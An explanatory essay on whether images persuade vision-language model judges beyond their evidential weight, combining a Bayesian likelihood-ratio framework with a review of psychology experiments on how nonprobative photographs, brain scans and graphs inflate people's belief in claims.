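# Do images persuade AI judges beyond their evidential weight?

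## What would it mean for an image to count for more than it should?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Researchers and developers increasingly use VLMs as judges, which score, compare or rule on claims, answers or the work of other AI systems. A picture may sway such a judge more than its value as evidence justifies. Photographs have had a similar effect on people. In psychology experiments, people were more likely to accept a trivia claim when it came with a related photograph, such as a giraffe's headshot with a claim about giraffes, even though the photograph gave no clue to whether the claim was true.

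Some studies find that the mere presence of an image shifts AI judges' verdicts, while others find that the judges neglect the image and follow the text. We cannot conclude much from either result until we have settled how far an image should move a judge.

### Why AI judges look at images

AI judges are usually used to grade answers. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes the usual forms of grading: scoring one answer from 1 to 5, choosing the better of two answers, and ranking a batch. When the question is about a chart or a photograph, a judge that cannot see the image cannot check the answer.

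Automated fact-checkers also use pictures, since so many online claims come with one, but adding pictures doesn't always make their verdicts more accurate. In *Is a Picture Worth a Thousand Words?* (2026), adding visual evidence to the text corrected 51 of the verdicts from OpenAI's GPT-4o but made 61 correct ones wrong.

AI judges also use screenshots to decide whether agents that operate computers have finished their tasks. A script can check the outcome, but *AgentHorizon* (2026) points out that developers must write a separate one for each task. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) says many researchers use models as judges because human reviewers are expensive. A judge may receive hundreds of screenshots in a single request, though *CUA-Universe* (2026) gives its judge at most 15. *CUA-Universe* notes that developers also use VLM judges to select training data, so a judge's mistakes can affect the next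 agent.

These judges can agree closely with people. In *WindowsWorld* (2026), a benchmark of agents working across several office programs, a VLM judge and two human annotators had a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.87 on 518 checkpoints. They disagreed mainly when the screen hid what had really happened, for example when a new window covered the result of an action that only seemed to have worked.

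Judges may also decide debates, in which two models argue for opposite answers before a less capable or less informed judge. In *Debating for Better Reasoning* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025), however, only the debaters saw the image.

### How far an image ought to move a judge

Suppose a judge reads the invented claim "The town closed its footbridge in March," knows nothing else about the matter, and gives it a 50% chance of being true. Someone then attaches a photograph to the claim.

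The photograph's evidential weight is how far it should change belief in the claim. The likelihood ratio measures it:

likelihood ratio = P(seeing the image if the claim is true) ÷ P(seeing the image if the claim is false)

Bayes' rule, the rule of probability for revising a belief on new evidence, takes a simple form when one writes beliefs as odds, meaning the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

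odds after the image = likelihood ratio × odds before the image

Suppose the judge starts at 50%, which is odds of 1, and the photograph shows the bridge on a sunny day some years ago. The writer could have found that photograph just as easily whether or not the town closed the bridge, so the ratio is 1 and the judge should stay at 50%. Such an image is nonprobative, meaning that it has no bearing on the claim's truth, even if it shows the claim's subject. A judge that moves to 58% has odds of 0.58 ÷ 0.42, or about 1.4. It has treated the photograph as if it were 1.4 times as likely to turn up when the bridge closed as when it didn't.

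Now suppose the photograph shows a barrier across the entrance. Say such a picture would turn up 60% of the time if the claim were true and 20% of the time if it were false, because towns also put up barriers for an afternoon's painting. The ratio is 3, so the judge should go to 75%. A judge that goes to 90% has acted on a ratio of 9, which is three times too large. Stopping at 60% would mean acting on a ratio of 1.5, half what it should be. Undercounting is as much an error as overcounting, and the studies in which judges follow the text and neglect the image concern undercounting.

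Logarithms make the errors easier to compare, because they turn the multiplication into addition:

excess = ln(odds after) − ln(odds before) − ln(likelihood ratio)

For the judge at 58% the excess is 0.32. For the judge at 90% it is 1.10, and for the one that stopped at 60% it is −0.69. Statisticians call the logarithm of the likelihood ratio the weight of evidence, as does *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025). Log-odds are preferable to percentage points because the change in points depends on where the judge started. The same shift of 0.32 in log-odds takes a claim from 50% to 58%, from 10% to 13%, and from 95% to 96%. Anyone counting points would think the photograph had almost no effect on the judge in the last case, even though it shifted the log-odds by the same amount in all three.

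*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) measures belief in language models this way, and for this reason. Its unit is the deciban, ten times the base-10 logarithm of the odds, in which the excess of 0.32 comes to 1.4. After sixteen pieces of scientific evidence, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had moved 1.39 decibans towards the truth on average, and Alibaba's Qwen3, which moved furthest, had moved 4.37. A drift from 50% to 58% over a sunny bridge is therefore about as large as Claude Opus 5's average movement.

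In practice the calculation is rarely this simple. Many judges give a verdict or a grade instead of a probability. A verdict of "true" or "false" hides any change in the judge's confidence that doesn't cross the threshold, and makes a tiny change that does cross it look large. A score of 4 out of 5 can't be converted to odds until someone works out how often answers with that score are right. The true ratio for a real photograph is also usually unknown, which is a good reason to experiment with nonprobative images, since 1 is the only ratio an experimenter can arrange in advance.

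### Kinds of image

In *Misinformed by images*, Newman and Schwarz (2024) classify images by how their content relates to the accompanying text. They argue that real photographs can mislead, as altered and generated images can, if they give a slanted view, show a different event, or merely share the text's topic. For weighing images, it helps to add a category for those that provide evidence about the claim, and a separate one for those that provide evidence but also stir up emotion.

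| Kind of image | Beside the footbridge claim | What it warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Decorative | The bridge on a sunny day | A ratio of 1 |
| Relevant but emotive | A walker bleeding beside a broken plank on the bridge | Something, since an accident makes a closure likelier; the shock adds nothing |
| Real, but from another event | A barrier on a bridge in another town | A ratio of about 1, if the judge knows where it comes from |
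| Fabricated | A generated picture of a barrier on this bridge | A ratio of about 1, if the judge knows it is fabricated |
| Probative | A barrier on this bridge, photographed in March | A ratio above 1 |

A slanted photograph, such as a close-up of a barrier that leaves out the open gate next to it, is evidence, but weaker evidence than it seems.

How much an image should count depends on what the judge knows. A judge that can't tell a genuine photograph from a borrowed or generated one has to allow for everyone who might have supplied it. If people who make false claims can produce a convincing picture of a barrier as often as honest people can photograph a real one, the picture turns up 60% of the time whether or not the claim is true, and its ratio falls from 3 to 1, however good it looks. Easy image generation therefore lowers the weight of all photographs from unknown sources, including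 genuine ones. A judge that keeps multiplying by 3 will then overcount them. Newman and Schwarz suggest that, in people, concern about deepfakes may similarly reduce trust in all images, making them less able to inform as well as to mislead.

Before good image generators existed, reusing real images under false labels was more common than fabricating them. Brennen, Simon and Nielsen (2021), in *Beyond (Mis)Representation*, examined 96 pieces of COVID-19 misinformation with visuals from the first three months of 2020. In more than half, the visuals served explicitly as evidence for the false claim, and most of those visuals were mislabelled rather than manipulated. The researchers found no deepfakes. Fabrication has since become easy, and it works on people. Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025), in *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, had 212 participants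 rate how realistic each picture looked and, separately, how much evidence it gave for its headline. Higher ratings on either measure were associated with more belief in false headlines. The two measures are distinct, because a picture can look completely realistic and still give no evidence for its headline.

### Directional bias and instability

Suppose a judge rules on 100 claims and calls 50 of them true. Someone then adds a decorative photograph to each claim, and the judge rules again. If eight verdicts change from "false" to "true" and none change back, the photographs have produced a directional bias in favour of the claims they accompany. If ten verdicts change in each direction, the photographs have produced instability without directional bias. The judge still calls 50 claims true, but a fifth of the verdicts have changed.

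Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What the Image Shows*, tested whether pictures push VLM judges towards the reading shown, and found that pictures changed the judges' labels but not consistently in that direction. They asked thirteen judges whether an idiom was figurative or literal in a given sentence (for example, whether someone who "kicked the bucket" died or knocked over a pail) and told them to disregard the accompanying picture. A picture of the correct reading changed 20.5% of the labels that the judges had given without one, and a picture of the wrong reading changed 19.4%. When the two pictures led to different labels, the labels followed the pictures in only 37% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Agreement with human annotators was 54.4% with no image, 53.7% with the matching picture and 54.7% with the misleading one, so checking agreement alone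 would have missed the pictures' effect.

Instability may be less serious than directional bias when results are averaged over many cases, but it is still a fault in each single case. It could also become a directional bias in favor of a party that can test ten pictures in private and submit the one that happened to win.

Some answers would change on a second run anyway, so experiments need a baseline for noise. *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026), which tests VLMs on medical images, includes a model whose randomness the experimenters could not switch off. They ran it three times on the same 60 items, and it gave the same answer every time on 57. Omar and colleagues instead left the picture in place and deleted the instruction to ignore it. This changed 11.6% of labels, far fewer than adding a picture did.

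### Saying "true" more often, and telling true from false

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse yes-or-no judgments, draws a related distinction. Let H be the share of true claims that a judge accepts and F the share of false claims it accepts, and let z convert each share into a position on the standard bell curve. Then:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Discrimination (d') is the judge's ability to tell true from false. Response bias (c) measures how readily the judge says "true", with lower values meaning more readily.

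Suppose a judge without pictures accepts 69% of true claims and 31% of false ones, so its d' is about 1 and its c is 0. With decorative photographs, it accepts 77% of true claims and 40% of false ones. Its d' is still about 1, but its c has dropped to −0.24. If half the claims are true, its accuracy has fallen only from 69% to 68.5%, while the share of claims it accepts has risen from 50% to 58.5%. Useful pictures might instead raise its acceptance of true claims to 84% and lower its acceptance of false ones to 16%, which would double d' and leave c at 0.

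Research on people shows that their lean towards believing or disbelieving claims can change separately from their ability to tell true from false. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis, found a stronger lean towards disbelief in studies whose headlines had pictures than in studies with headlines alone, but no difference in how well participants told true news from false. This is the opposite of the lean the giraffe experiments would suggest, though the comparison is between different studies, which may differ in many other ways. In *A Picture Corrects a Thousand Words*, Pulm, Gast and Rummel (2024) found that nonprobative photographs did not make people more likely to judge statements true, but that feedback on the statements improved people's ability to tell true from false when photographs accompanied the feedback.

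### Choosing what to compare the image with

A presence effect is a change in a verdict caused by an image being there, whatever it shows. Whether an experiment can detect one depends on its comparison condition.

The obvious comparison is between judgments of the same claim with and without an image. This measures the image's total effect but can't isolate the cause, because the presence of an image, its content and the form of the input all change together. If Omar and colleagues had compared only a misleading image with no image, they would have attributed the change to misleading content, even though the matching image produced it too. When the image is relevant evidence, removing it also removes the judge's means of checking the claim. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), judges without the image showed a stronger bias towards informative answers than judges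 with it, by up to 18.6%.

A blank image, such as a plain grey rectangle, tests whether receiving a picture affects the judge's verdict regardless of what the picture shows. If the rectangle shifts verdicts as far as the sunny bridge does, the bridge picture's content doesn't explain the shift. However, a judge may mistake a blank image for a failed upload. *Conviction Without Evidence* handles absent and unreadable images by telling the model it may abstain and separately recording whether it acknowledges that it has nothing to look at.

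An unrelated image, such as a teapot beside the footbridge claim, adds visual content with no link to the subject, but it may not be neutral, at least for people. Newman, Garry and colleagues (2015) found in *Truthiness and falsiness of trivia claims depend on judgmental contexts* that related photographs made claims seem truer and unrelated ones made them seem falser, and that both effects disappeared when each participant saw only one type of presentation. An experiment that compared related pictures only with unrelated ones would therefore measure the sum of the two effects as if it were one effect. Omar and colleagues did not test an unrelated picture, so their result doesn't show whether a teapot would have affected the judges as much.

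A verbal description ("a wooden footbridge, sunshine, nobody about") gives the judge roughly the same information as the picture. If it persuades the judge as much as the picture does, the cause is the extra detail and has little to do with vision. Descriptions have persuaded people about as well as photographs have. The comparison is harder to interpret for probative images, because any description leaves something out, and the missing detail may be the evidence.

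The most informative comparison pairs the same image with two opposite claims. The judge sees the photograph of the sunny bridge with "The town closed its footbridge in March" and, in a separate run, with "The town kept its footbridge open throughout March". Evidence for one claim is equally strong evidence against the other, so a consistent judge's two shifts in log-odds add up to zero. If a judge moves from 50% to 58% on both claims, its probabilities add up to 116%. Half the sum of the two shifts measures the push towards whichever claim the image accompanies, and half the difference measures the weight the judge gave to the image's content. For this judge, the push is 0.32 and the content weight is zero. For a judge that moved from 50% to 65% on "closed" and stayed at 50% on "open", both would be 0.31. If the judge's starting probabilities for the two claims differ, the experimenter measures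 each shift from that claim's own no-image baseline.

### Is attaching a photograph itself a kind of evidence?

One could reasonably object to calling the judge at 58% mistaken. Someone who attaches a photograph of the bridge has gone to some trouble and may have been there. If careful or well-placed sources attach photographs more often, and are right more often, then attaching one is weak evidence for the claim even when the photograph shows nothing relevant, and the judge is justified in moving a little.

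How little is an empirical matter. If 44% of true claims and 40% of false ones came with a photograph, the ratio would be 1.1 and the judge should go to 52%. False claims certainly come with plenty of pictures. Brennen and colleagues started from 225 false or misleading items and ended up with 96 that contained an image or video and were still accessible, about 43%. At that rate, some 59% of comparable true claims would have to carry one before the attachment alone justified a move to 58%. (Fact-checkers' choices shaped that sample, so the figure is a rough guide at best.)

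The opposite-claim test answers the objection more directly. The experimenter attaches the photograph to both claims, so it accompanies a true statement exactly as often as a false one, and its presence has a likelihood ratio of 1 within the experiment. Nothing about a photograph, including the effort or access needed to take it, can make it more likely both that the bridge closed and that it stayed open.

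One could still object that the judge saw each claim separately and may reasonably have assumed that each came from a different source who had taken the trouble to find a picture. The experimenter can rule this out by showing the judge both claims together, each with the photograph, or by telling it that the pictures were assigned at random. If adding the photograph still pushes the two probabilities above 100% in total, or if a judge that knows about the random assignment still favours the claims with pictures, the remaining effect is more than the pictures' evidential weight justifies.

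## Do photographs that prove nothing make people believe a claim?

Psychologists have run something close to the opposite-claim test on people. In *Nonprobative photographs (or words) inflate truthiness*, Newman, Garry and colleagues (2012) showed students the names of celebrities, some with a photograph. Half the students judged the claim that each person was alive, and the other half judged the claim that each was dead. The photographs made both groups more likely to answer "true". The researchers called this the truthiness effect, after the comedian Stephen Colbert's word for truth that comes from the gut. It is the rise in "true" judgments when a claim appears with related material that gives no evidence of whether the claim is true.

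Other researchers have since replicated the effect many times, though it is usually modest and disappears under some conditions. Findings that brain scans and graphs persuade people in a similar way have held up less well.

### The celebrity and trivia experiments

In the first experiment (1A), 92 psychology students in New Zealand judged 80 names, half of them fairly familiar and half obscure. Half the names came with a photograph of the person at work. John Key's, for example, showed the then prime minister of New Zealand at a podium with microphones and a flag. Students had three seconds to answer, and the researchers did not record slower answers, which made up about a tenth of the total. Experiment 1B repeated the procedure with 48 students in Canada and a new set of names, this time including slow answers.

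The photographs lowered c, the measure of response bias, in both experiments, meaning that students said "true" more readily. The effect size, measured as partial eta squared, was .05 in 1A and .19 in 1B. Partial eta squared is the share of the variation in c that the photographs account for once other known sources of variation are set aside. Later research mostly uses Cohen's d, which for these experiments is roughly the average change in c divided by how much that change varies from person to person. On that scale, the effects are about 0.23 and 0.47.

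A picture of a man at a podium is at most weak evidence that he is alive. Students who used it as evidence should have become more willing to believe he was alive and less willing to believe he was dead. Instead, the photographs made students more willing to believe whichever claim they were judging, with no reliable difference between the two. Under the opposite-claim test, the experiments therefore detected no effect of what the photographs showed.

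In both experiments, the effect was statistically significant for obscure names but not for familiar ones. The difference between the two was itself significant only in 1B, which weakens the evidence that photographs have more effect when a name is obscure. However, a later study by Abed, Fenn and Pezdek (2017) also found that photographs raised belief in descriptions of little-known people more than in descriptions of well-known ones.

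Experiment 2 tested whether the effect depended on photographs. Of 54 students judging obscure names, half saw photographs with some of the names, and half saw short descriptions taken from those photographs. The description for Key would have read "white male; short brown straight hair; political leader; podium". Students were again more likely to say "true" when a name came with a photograph or description (partial eta squared .17), and the effect was about as large for descriptions as for photographs. With about 27 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between the two. Still, the result counts against the idea that people were simply trusting photographs as records of fact.

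In Experiment 3, seventy students judged general-knowledge claims instead of claims about celebrities. One was "Macadamia nuts are in the same evolutionary family as peaches", which came with a picture of macadamia nuts half the time. Photographs again raised the rate of "true" answers (partial eta squared .09). The effect was significant for difficult claims, which people get right 40% to 60% of the time, and not for easy ones, but the difference between the two was again not significant. In the earlier experiments, students had leaned towards "false" when they saw no photograph, so the photographs might only have cancelled that lean. Experiment 3 ruled this out, because students leaned towards "true" even without photographs, and photographs pushed them further.

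Photographs affect response bias, which is how readily people call a claim true. In the eight experiments of *Truthiness and Falsiness of Trivia Claims Depend on Judgmental Contexts* (2015), a paper mostly by the same researchers, photographs had no consistent effect on d', a measure of how well people tell true claims from false ones.

The 2015 experiments also help answer the objection that attaching a photograph is itself a kind of evidence. Most of them began with 16 easy practice claims, in which photographs accompanied true and false statements equally often, so participants could have noticed that having a photograph didn't make a claim more likely to be true. Related photographs still increased belief in the difficult claims that followed, and the increase was similar in an experiment without the practice claims.

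### How long the effect lasts

A photograph can keep making a claim more believable after it is removed. In *The effect of nonprobative photographs on truthiness persists over time*, Fenn, Newman and colleagues (2013) had people judge whether trivia claims were true, half of them shown with photographs. For example, the claim that the Mona Lisa has no eyebrows came with a picture of someone looking at the painting from a distance. Two days later, the same people judged the same claims again without photographs. They were still more likely to judge a claim true if it had originally come with a photograph, and the effect was about as large as before.

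One weakness of this design is that everyone had already answered every question once, so someone who remembered saying "true" on Monday could repeat it on Wednesday. *The Photo-Truthiness Effect* (King-Nyberg, 2025), a master's thesis from the University of Victoria in Canada, reports experiments that avoid this problem, though over minutes instead of days. Some participants first saw the claims, half of which had photographs, without judging whether they were true. They then spent several minutes on an unrelated task before judging the claims without photographs. They were still more inclined to believe the claims that had come with photographs, even though they had no earlier answers to repeat.

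In one of these experiments, participants saw the photographs alone and the claims only later. The effect nearly disappeared (d = 0.03). A photograph seems to make a claim more believable only if people see the two together.

Not every study has found the effect, or found that it lasts. Pulm and colleagues tested 98 people online in two sessions 48 hours apart, and the photographs made no difference in either.

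### When it disappears or reverses

The first three experiments of 2015, with about 200 people each, mixed claims that had a related photograph, an unrelated one (such as a rubbish bin beside the claim about macadamia nuts) or none. Related photographs shifted response bias (c) by 0.16 towards "true". With that shift, someone who can't tell true claims from false ones and would otherwise say "true" half the time would say it about 56% of the time.

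Unrelated photographs had no effect on belief, though people don't seem to have ignored them. In a fourth experiment, 65 British students took about 0.3 seconds longer to judge a claim when it came with a photograph, whether or not the photograph was related. All 87 claims in that experiment were false, but related photographs raised belief in them from 5.06 to 5.25 on a nine-point scale.

In the next two experiments, each person saw only related or only unrelated photographs, along with some claims that had no picture. Related photographs again moved c towards "true", by 0.17, but this time unrelated photographs moved it towards "false", by 0.10. An irrelevant picture can therefore make people less likely to believe a claim, at least when they are not also seeing relevant ones.

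In the last two experiments, with 301 people each, every person saw only related photographs, only unrelated photographs or no photographs. Neither kind of photograph had a detectable effect. King-Nyberg notes that comparing separate groups may miss a small effect. That is a reasonable concern about either experiment alone, but the pooled estimate for related photographs was −0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.07. Even the top of that range is less than half the effect found when people saw claims with and without photographs side by side.

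People appear to find a claim more believable when it has a picture and the claims around it don't. The usual explanation is that the picture makes that claim easier to take in than the others.

Even a related photograph can make people less likely to believe a claim. King-Nyberg describes two studies by Zhang, Newman and Schwarz (2021), in which people judged predictions that one commodity would rise more in price than another. A picture of the first commodity made people more likely to accept the prediction, and a picture of the second made them less likely to. Both pictures were on topic, but neither contained any information about prices. The tone of a claim may also matter. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* (Nadarevic, Reber and colleagues, 2020) summarises earlier work by Cardwell and colleagues, in which photographs increased belief in positive claims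 but not in negative ones.

The effect also failed to appear in a misinformation experiment, a standard test of memory in which people witness an event, later receive misleading details about it, and often come to accept those details as part of what happened. *Photographs and the Misinformation Effect*, by Bogart, Loftus and colleagues, added nonprobative photographs to this procedure. The misleading details had their usual effect, but the photographs did not increase "true" responses. Garry and Newman, who had led the original truthiness research, were among the researchers, so hostility to the idea or unfamiliarity with the methods is unlikely to explain the failure. Perhaps the photographs had no effect because people who have seen an event can consult their memory of it, however unreliable, whereas someone guessing about macadamia nuts has little besides the photograph to go on.

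### How large and how reliable the effect is

King-Nyberg's thesis reports six experiments with about 1,750 participants, the largest set of tests described here. All six were preregistered, meaning that the researchers recorded their plans in advance. Each participant judged 56 trivia claims, half of them paired with a photograph. Some participants saw the photograph while judging the claim, as in the original experiments, and others saw it beforehand, as in the procedure described above. King-Nyberg expected the effect to be stronger when the photograph came first, because people might be less likely to notice its influence and correct for it.

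| Experiments | Participants | Effect with photograph in view (d) | Effect with photograph seen earlier (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3, pooled | 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 202 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 275 | 0.11, not significant | 0.03, not significant (photographs shown without claims) |
| 6 | 275 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

In Experiment 6, participants who had the photograph in view called 58% of claims with a photograph true, compared with 54% of claims without one. For participants who had seen the photograph earlier, the figures were 76% and 71%. The effect was not significantly larger with the earlier photographs in any single experiment. An analysis of all the individual judgments found a difference, but King-Nyberg considered it too small to be meaningful.

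Experiment 5 produced a null result, even though participants with the photograph in view followed the same procedure as in Experiment 4. King-Nyberg attributes this to chance. Simulations based on the earlier experiments suggested that 255 people were needed for a 90% chance of detecting the effect in this procedure, and Experiment 5 had 138. King-Nyberg leaves Experiment 5 out of the pooled results, which give a d of 0.21 with the photograph in view. Leaving out a null result tends to inflate the estimate, but the difference here is small, as weighting all six experiments by their number of participants gives a d of about 0.19.

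Others have found similar effects. King-Nyberg reviewed a selection of earlier studies and put the typical effect at around d = 0.20, but warned that journals' preference for positive results may have inflated it. No formal meta-analysis of the photograph effect existed when the thesis appeared in 2025. Repetition also makes people believe a statement more, and that effect is much better documented. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies of it, with 31,184 participants.

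Repetition also seems to affect belief far more than photographs do. In King-Nyberg's fourth experiment, participants who had read the claims once before called 73% of them true, compared with 56% for participants who had not. Photographs changed the share of claims called true by about three percentage points.

Nadarevic and colleagues directly compared photographs with other influences in three experiments, on 87, 91 and 64 students, and found that the photographs had no detectable effect. In the first experiment, students gave statements with a picture an average rating of 4.06 on a six-point truth scale, and statements without one 4.04. Attributing a statement to an expert instead of an unqualified layperson changed the average rating by 0.63 points. In the third experiment, the researchers laid out the statements like Facebook posts from real or invented news outlets, and the pictures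 still had no significant effect.

These null results are some reason to think that the effect is weaker than d = 0.20 in such settings, perhaps because a named source gives people a better basis for judging the claim, but they are not a strong reason to think it doesn't exist. If the true effect is 0.20, an experiment with 64 to 98 people has at most an even chance of detecting it. The chance that the three experiments by Nadarevic and colleagues and the one by Pulm and colleagues would all miss it is about one in ten. In all three Nadarevic experiments, the small difference was in the expected direction.

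The effect of a photograph also varied widely between claims. Across King-Nyberg's experiments, participants agreed closely on which claims were believable, but the photograph's effect on any given claim was much less stable. When the photograph was in view, participants believed 12 of the 56 claims less than they did without one. Two of the clearest cases were "Alberto Fujimori was the president of Peru" and "The mouth of a sea urchin is on its top". Participants also believed the sea urchin claim less when they had seen the photograph earlier.

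King-Nyberg suggests that participants may have read some of these photographs as evidence against the claim. A sea urchin's mouth is on its underside, so a picture of the animal from above, with no mouth visible, would be probative. A photograph that seems irrelevant to experimenters can therefore still be evidence. Removing the five claims with the largest reversals raised the effect with the photograph in view from 0.21 to 0.28. King-Nyberg picked those five after seeing the results, which guaranteed some increase, so the higher figure is a poor estimate of the effect for new claims.

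Photographs also seem to have less effect when people answer slowly. According to King-Nyberg's model of the response times, people who answered in two seconds said "true" 73% of the time with a photograph and 67% without. At ten seconds the figures were 56% and 54%. This fits the idea that the effect arises in quick, intuitive judgments, and the three-second limit in the first experiments may have strengthened it. But nobody assigned participants to answer slowly, so the slow answers may have come from more careful people or from claims that were harder to believe anyway.

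### Brain scans and graphs

A snapshot of macadamia nuts can make a claim more believable, and a picture that looks scientific might do so even more. The best-known evidence is from *Seeing is believing* (McCabe and Castel, 2008), in which 156 students read short articles about invented brain studies. The articles contained poor reasoning, such as the argument that watching television improves mathematical ability because both television and arithmetic activate the temporal lobe. Each student read one article with a brain image, one with a bar graph and one with text alone. The image and the graph repeated information already in the text. Students rated the reasoning highest when the article had a brain image (d = 0.26), and rated it no higher with a bar graph than with text alone.

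A second experiment, with 128 students, compared the brain image with a colourful map of brain activity that was just as complex but less recognisable as a brain. The brain image did slightly better (d = 0.20), but the difference is significant at the usual level only in a one-sided test. In the third experiment, McCabe and Castel gave 108 students a real BBC article on detecting lies with brain scans. The students agreed more with its conclusion when it came with a brain image (d = 0.40).

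The third result was the largest, but later experiments mostly failed to reproduce it. In *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment ten times with a total of 1,971 people, including schoolchildren, students, members of the public and online workers. They had planned to build on the finding and began the replications when they could not reproduce it. Only one of the ten was statistically significant on its own. Combined with the original data, they showed a difference of 0.07 points on a four-point scale (confidence interval 0.00 to 0.14), compared with 0.26 points in the original experiment.

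The same researchers found that scientific language was more persuasive than the scientific picture. When they pooled five further experiments of their own with the original study, neuroscience wording made bad explanations of psychological findings more satisfying by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale. The BBC article was already full of such wording, which may have left the picture little to add. Munoz (2013) reports that experiments by Cayce Hook and Martha Farah similarly suggested that neuroscience may have special persuasive power, but that the images are not necessarily its source. *Visual Attention and the Neuroimage Bias* (Baker, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2013) recounts that most experiments isolating the effect of brain scans on mock jurors' verdicts have also found none.

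This refutation has a gap, because Michael and colleagues gave each person one article, with or without the brain image, and ordinary photographs have no detectable effect in that kind of design either. In McCabe and Castel's first two experiments, each student read several articles with different pictures, and the effects of 0.26 and 0.20 are about the size that ordinary photographs produce in mixed lists. A brain image might therefore give an article a small advantage over the others a student reads, as a picture of macadamia nuts does, without having any special scientific authority. In *Fooled By the Brain*, Schweitzer, Baker and Risko (2013) found that a brain-image bias can appear under the right conditions, and they expected it to be limited to certain contexts.

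Tal and Wansink (2014), in *Blinded with science*, reported that trivial graphs and formulas made people more likely to believe that a product worked. In the result that drew most attention, 67% of participants believed a claim about a new drug when they read it as text, and 97% believed it when a simple graph repeated the same information, according to Mic's *Want to Change Someone's Mind?*. This difference of 30 percentage points is several times as large as any effect in the photograph experiments. Tal and Wansink attributed the effect to the association between graphs and science.

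Dragicevic and Jansen tried to replicate the finding four times, on two crowdsourcing platforms, and could not. Aviz's *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?* (2017) outlines their alternative explanation for the original result, which is that the chart may have helped people work out how effective the drug was. Taken together, their experiments suggested that the chart did improve understanding.

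A graph that repeats the text adds no evidence for a reader who has already understood the text, so any further rise in belief is excess. But if the reader had misread the numbers and the graph corrects the mistake, the rise may be fully justified. To distinguish these cases, researchers need to test comprehension separately from belief.

The evidence that images persuade is therefore stronger for ordinary photographs than for brain scans or graphs, though the effect is small. King-Nyberg's analysis of 81,424 judgments, which leaves out Experiment 5, found that showing a photograph multiplied the odds of a "true" answer by 1.17. That is a shift of 0.16 in log-odds, half the shift in the sunny footbridge case, where the judge moved from 50% to 58%. The comparison is rough because the analysis measured people's answers, not their confidence.

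## Why do such photographs work on people, and would the same causes act on a model?

Psychologists have three main explanations for the truthiness effect. In the fluency account, a photograph makes a claim easier to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. In the pseudo-evidence account, people use the photograph to think up support for the claim. In the conversational account, they assume that whoever attached the photograph did so because it supports the claim.

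The evidence from people favours fluency but does not rule out the other two explanations. Which explanation is right matters for AI judges because each has a different counterpart in a model and would need a different test.

### How each explanation works

Fluency is the ease with which someone takes in and thinks about information. Newman and Zhang (2020), in *Truthiness*, describe how a photograph could increase it. A headshot of a giraffe helps a reader recall other facts about giraffes, and it makes the claim that giraffes cannot jump easier to imagine and understand. The reader notices that the claim is easy to process but not that the photograph is the reason. Ease is often a reasonable clue to truth, because people find a claim easier to process when it fits what they already know or when they have heard it before, but a photograph can also make a false claim easier to process.

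Photographs can also make people feel that they know more than they do. In an experiment that Newman and Zhang describe, people said they knew more about how watches work when they saw a photograph of a watch face, but their explanations were no better.

If fluency is the cause, a photograph should help most when a claim is hard to picture without one. Newman and Zhang report this pattern for wine labels, where a photograph's effect depended on how much it helped people understand an unfamiliar word in the wine's name. Repetition, rhyme and clear audio also seem to make claims more believable, which suggests a common cause. However, *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect* (2026) notes that only the effect of repetition is very robust, and that other ways of making statements easier to process, such as stronger visual contrast, have given mixed results.

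The pseudo-evidence account involves more active thinking. In a pilot for *Truthiness and Falsiness of Trivia Claims Depend on Judgmental Contexts*, a participant who was thinking aloud accepted the claim that macadamia nuts are related to peaches "because they kind of look like peaches". People tend to look for support for an idea they are considering, and a photograph gives them somewhere to look. (The paper itself uses "pseudoevidence" more broadly, to include the feeling of fluency. Here it means only the supporting thoughts.)

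If photographs affected belief only because people searched them for support, an unrelated photograph, such as a lizard beside a claim about thermometers, should make no difference. That fits the 2015 experiments that mixed related and unrelated photographs, but not those in which unrelated photographs made claims less believable. Fluency can explain the drop, because an irrelevant picture is distracting. King-Nyberg's finding that photographs had less effect on slow answers also fits fluency better than a deliberate search.

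The conversational account draws on the philosopher Paul Grice's observation that people expect speakers to say only what is relevant. A participant may therefore assume that an experimenter would show a photograph of macadamia nuts only if it helped answer the question. Outside the laboratory this inference can be sensible, because the choice to attach a photograph can itself be weak evidence. In the 2012 experiments, verbal descriptions worked about as well as photographs, which also fits this account because a description, too, seems to have been included for a reason.

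### Photographs that lower belief

For a simple claim such as "Turtles are deaf", all three accounts imply that a picture of a turtle will increase belief. In *When photos backfire*, Zhang, Newman and Schwarz (2021) chose comparisons because the accounts would make different predictions about them. In "Shrimp will have increased more in price than roses", shrimp is the subject and roses are the referent, the thing the subject is compared to.

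Earlier research suggests that people making a comparison think about the subject first and then check it against the referent. If fluency is the cause, a photograph of shrimp should help and a photograph of roses should hinder. If people instead treat any relevant photograph as support, both should increase belief.

Zhang and colleagues ran the experiment twice on online workers in the United States, with 603 people and then 597. Each person judged twelve predictions about prices in three months' time. Four came with a photograph of the subject, four with a photograph of the referent and four with none. Half the participants judged familiar commodities, such as shrimp and roses, and half judged unfamiliar ones, such as betel and leghorn. The researchers reversed the comparisons for some participants, so that each commodity was the subject for some people and the referent for others.

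| Experiment and commodities | "True" with subject photograph | "True" with no photograph | "True" with referent photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, unfamiliar | 61.5% | 52.6% | 49.7% |
| 1, familiar | 54.0% | 53.6% | 45.8% |
| 2, unfamiliar | 58.0% | 51.0% | 52.1% |
| 2, familiar | 53.8% | 52.3% | 47.0% |

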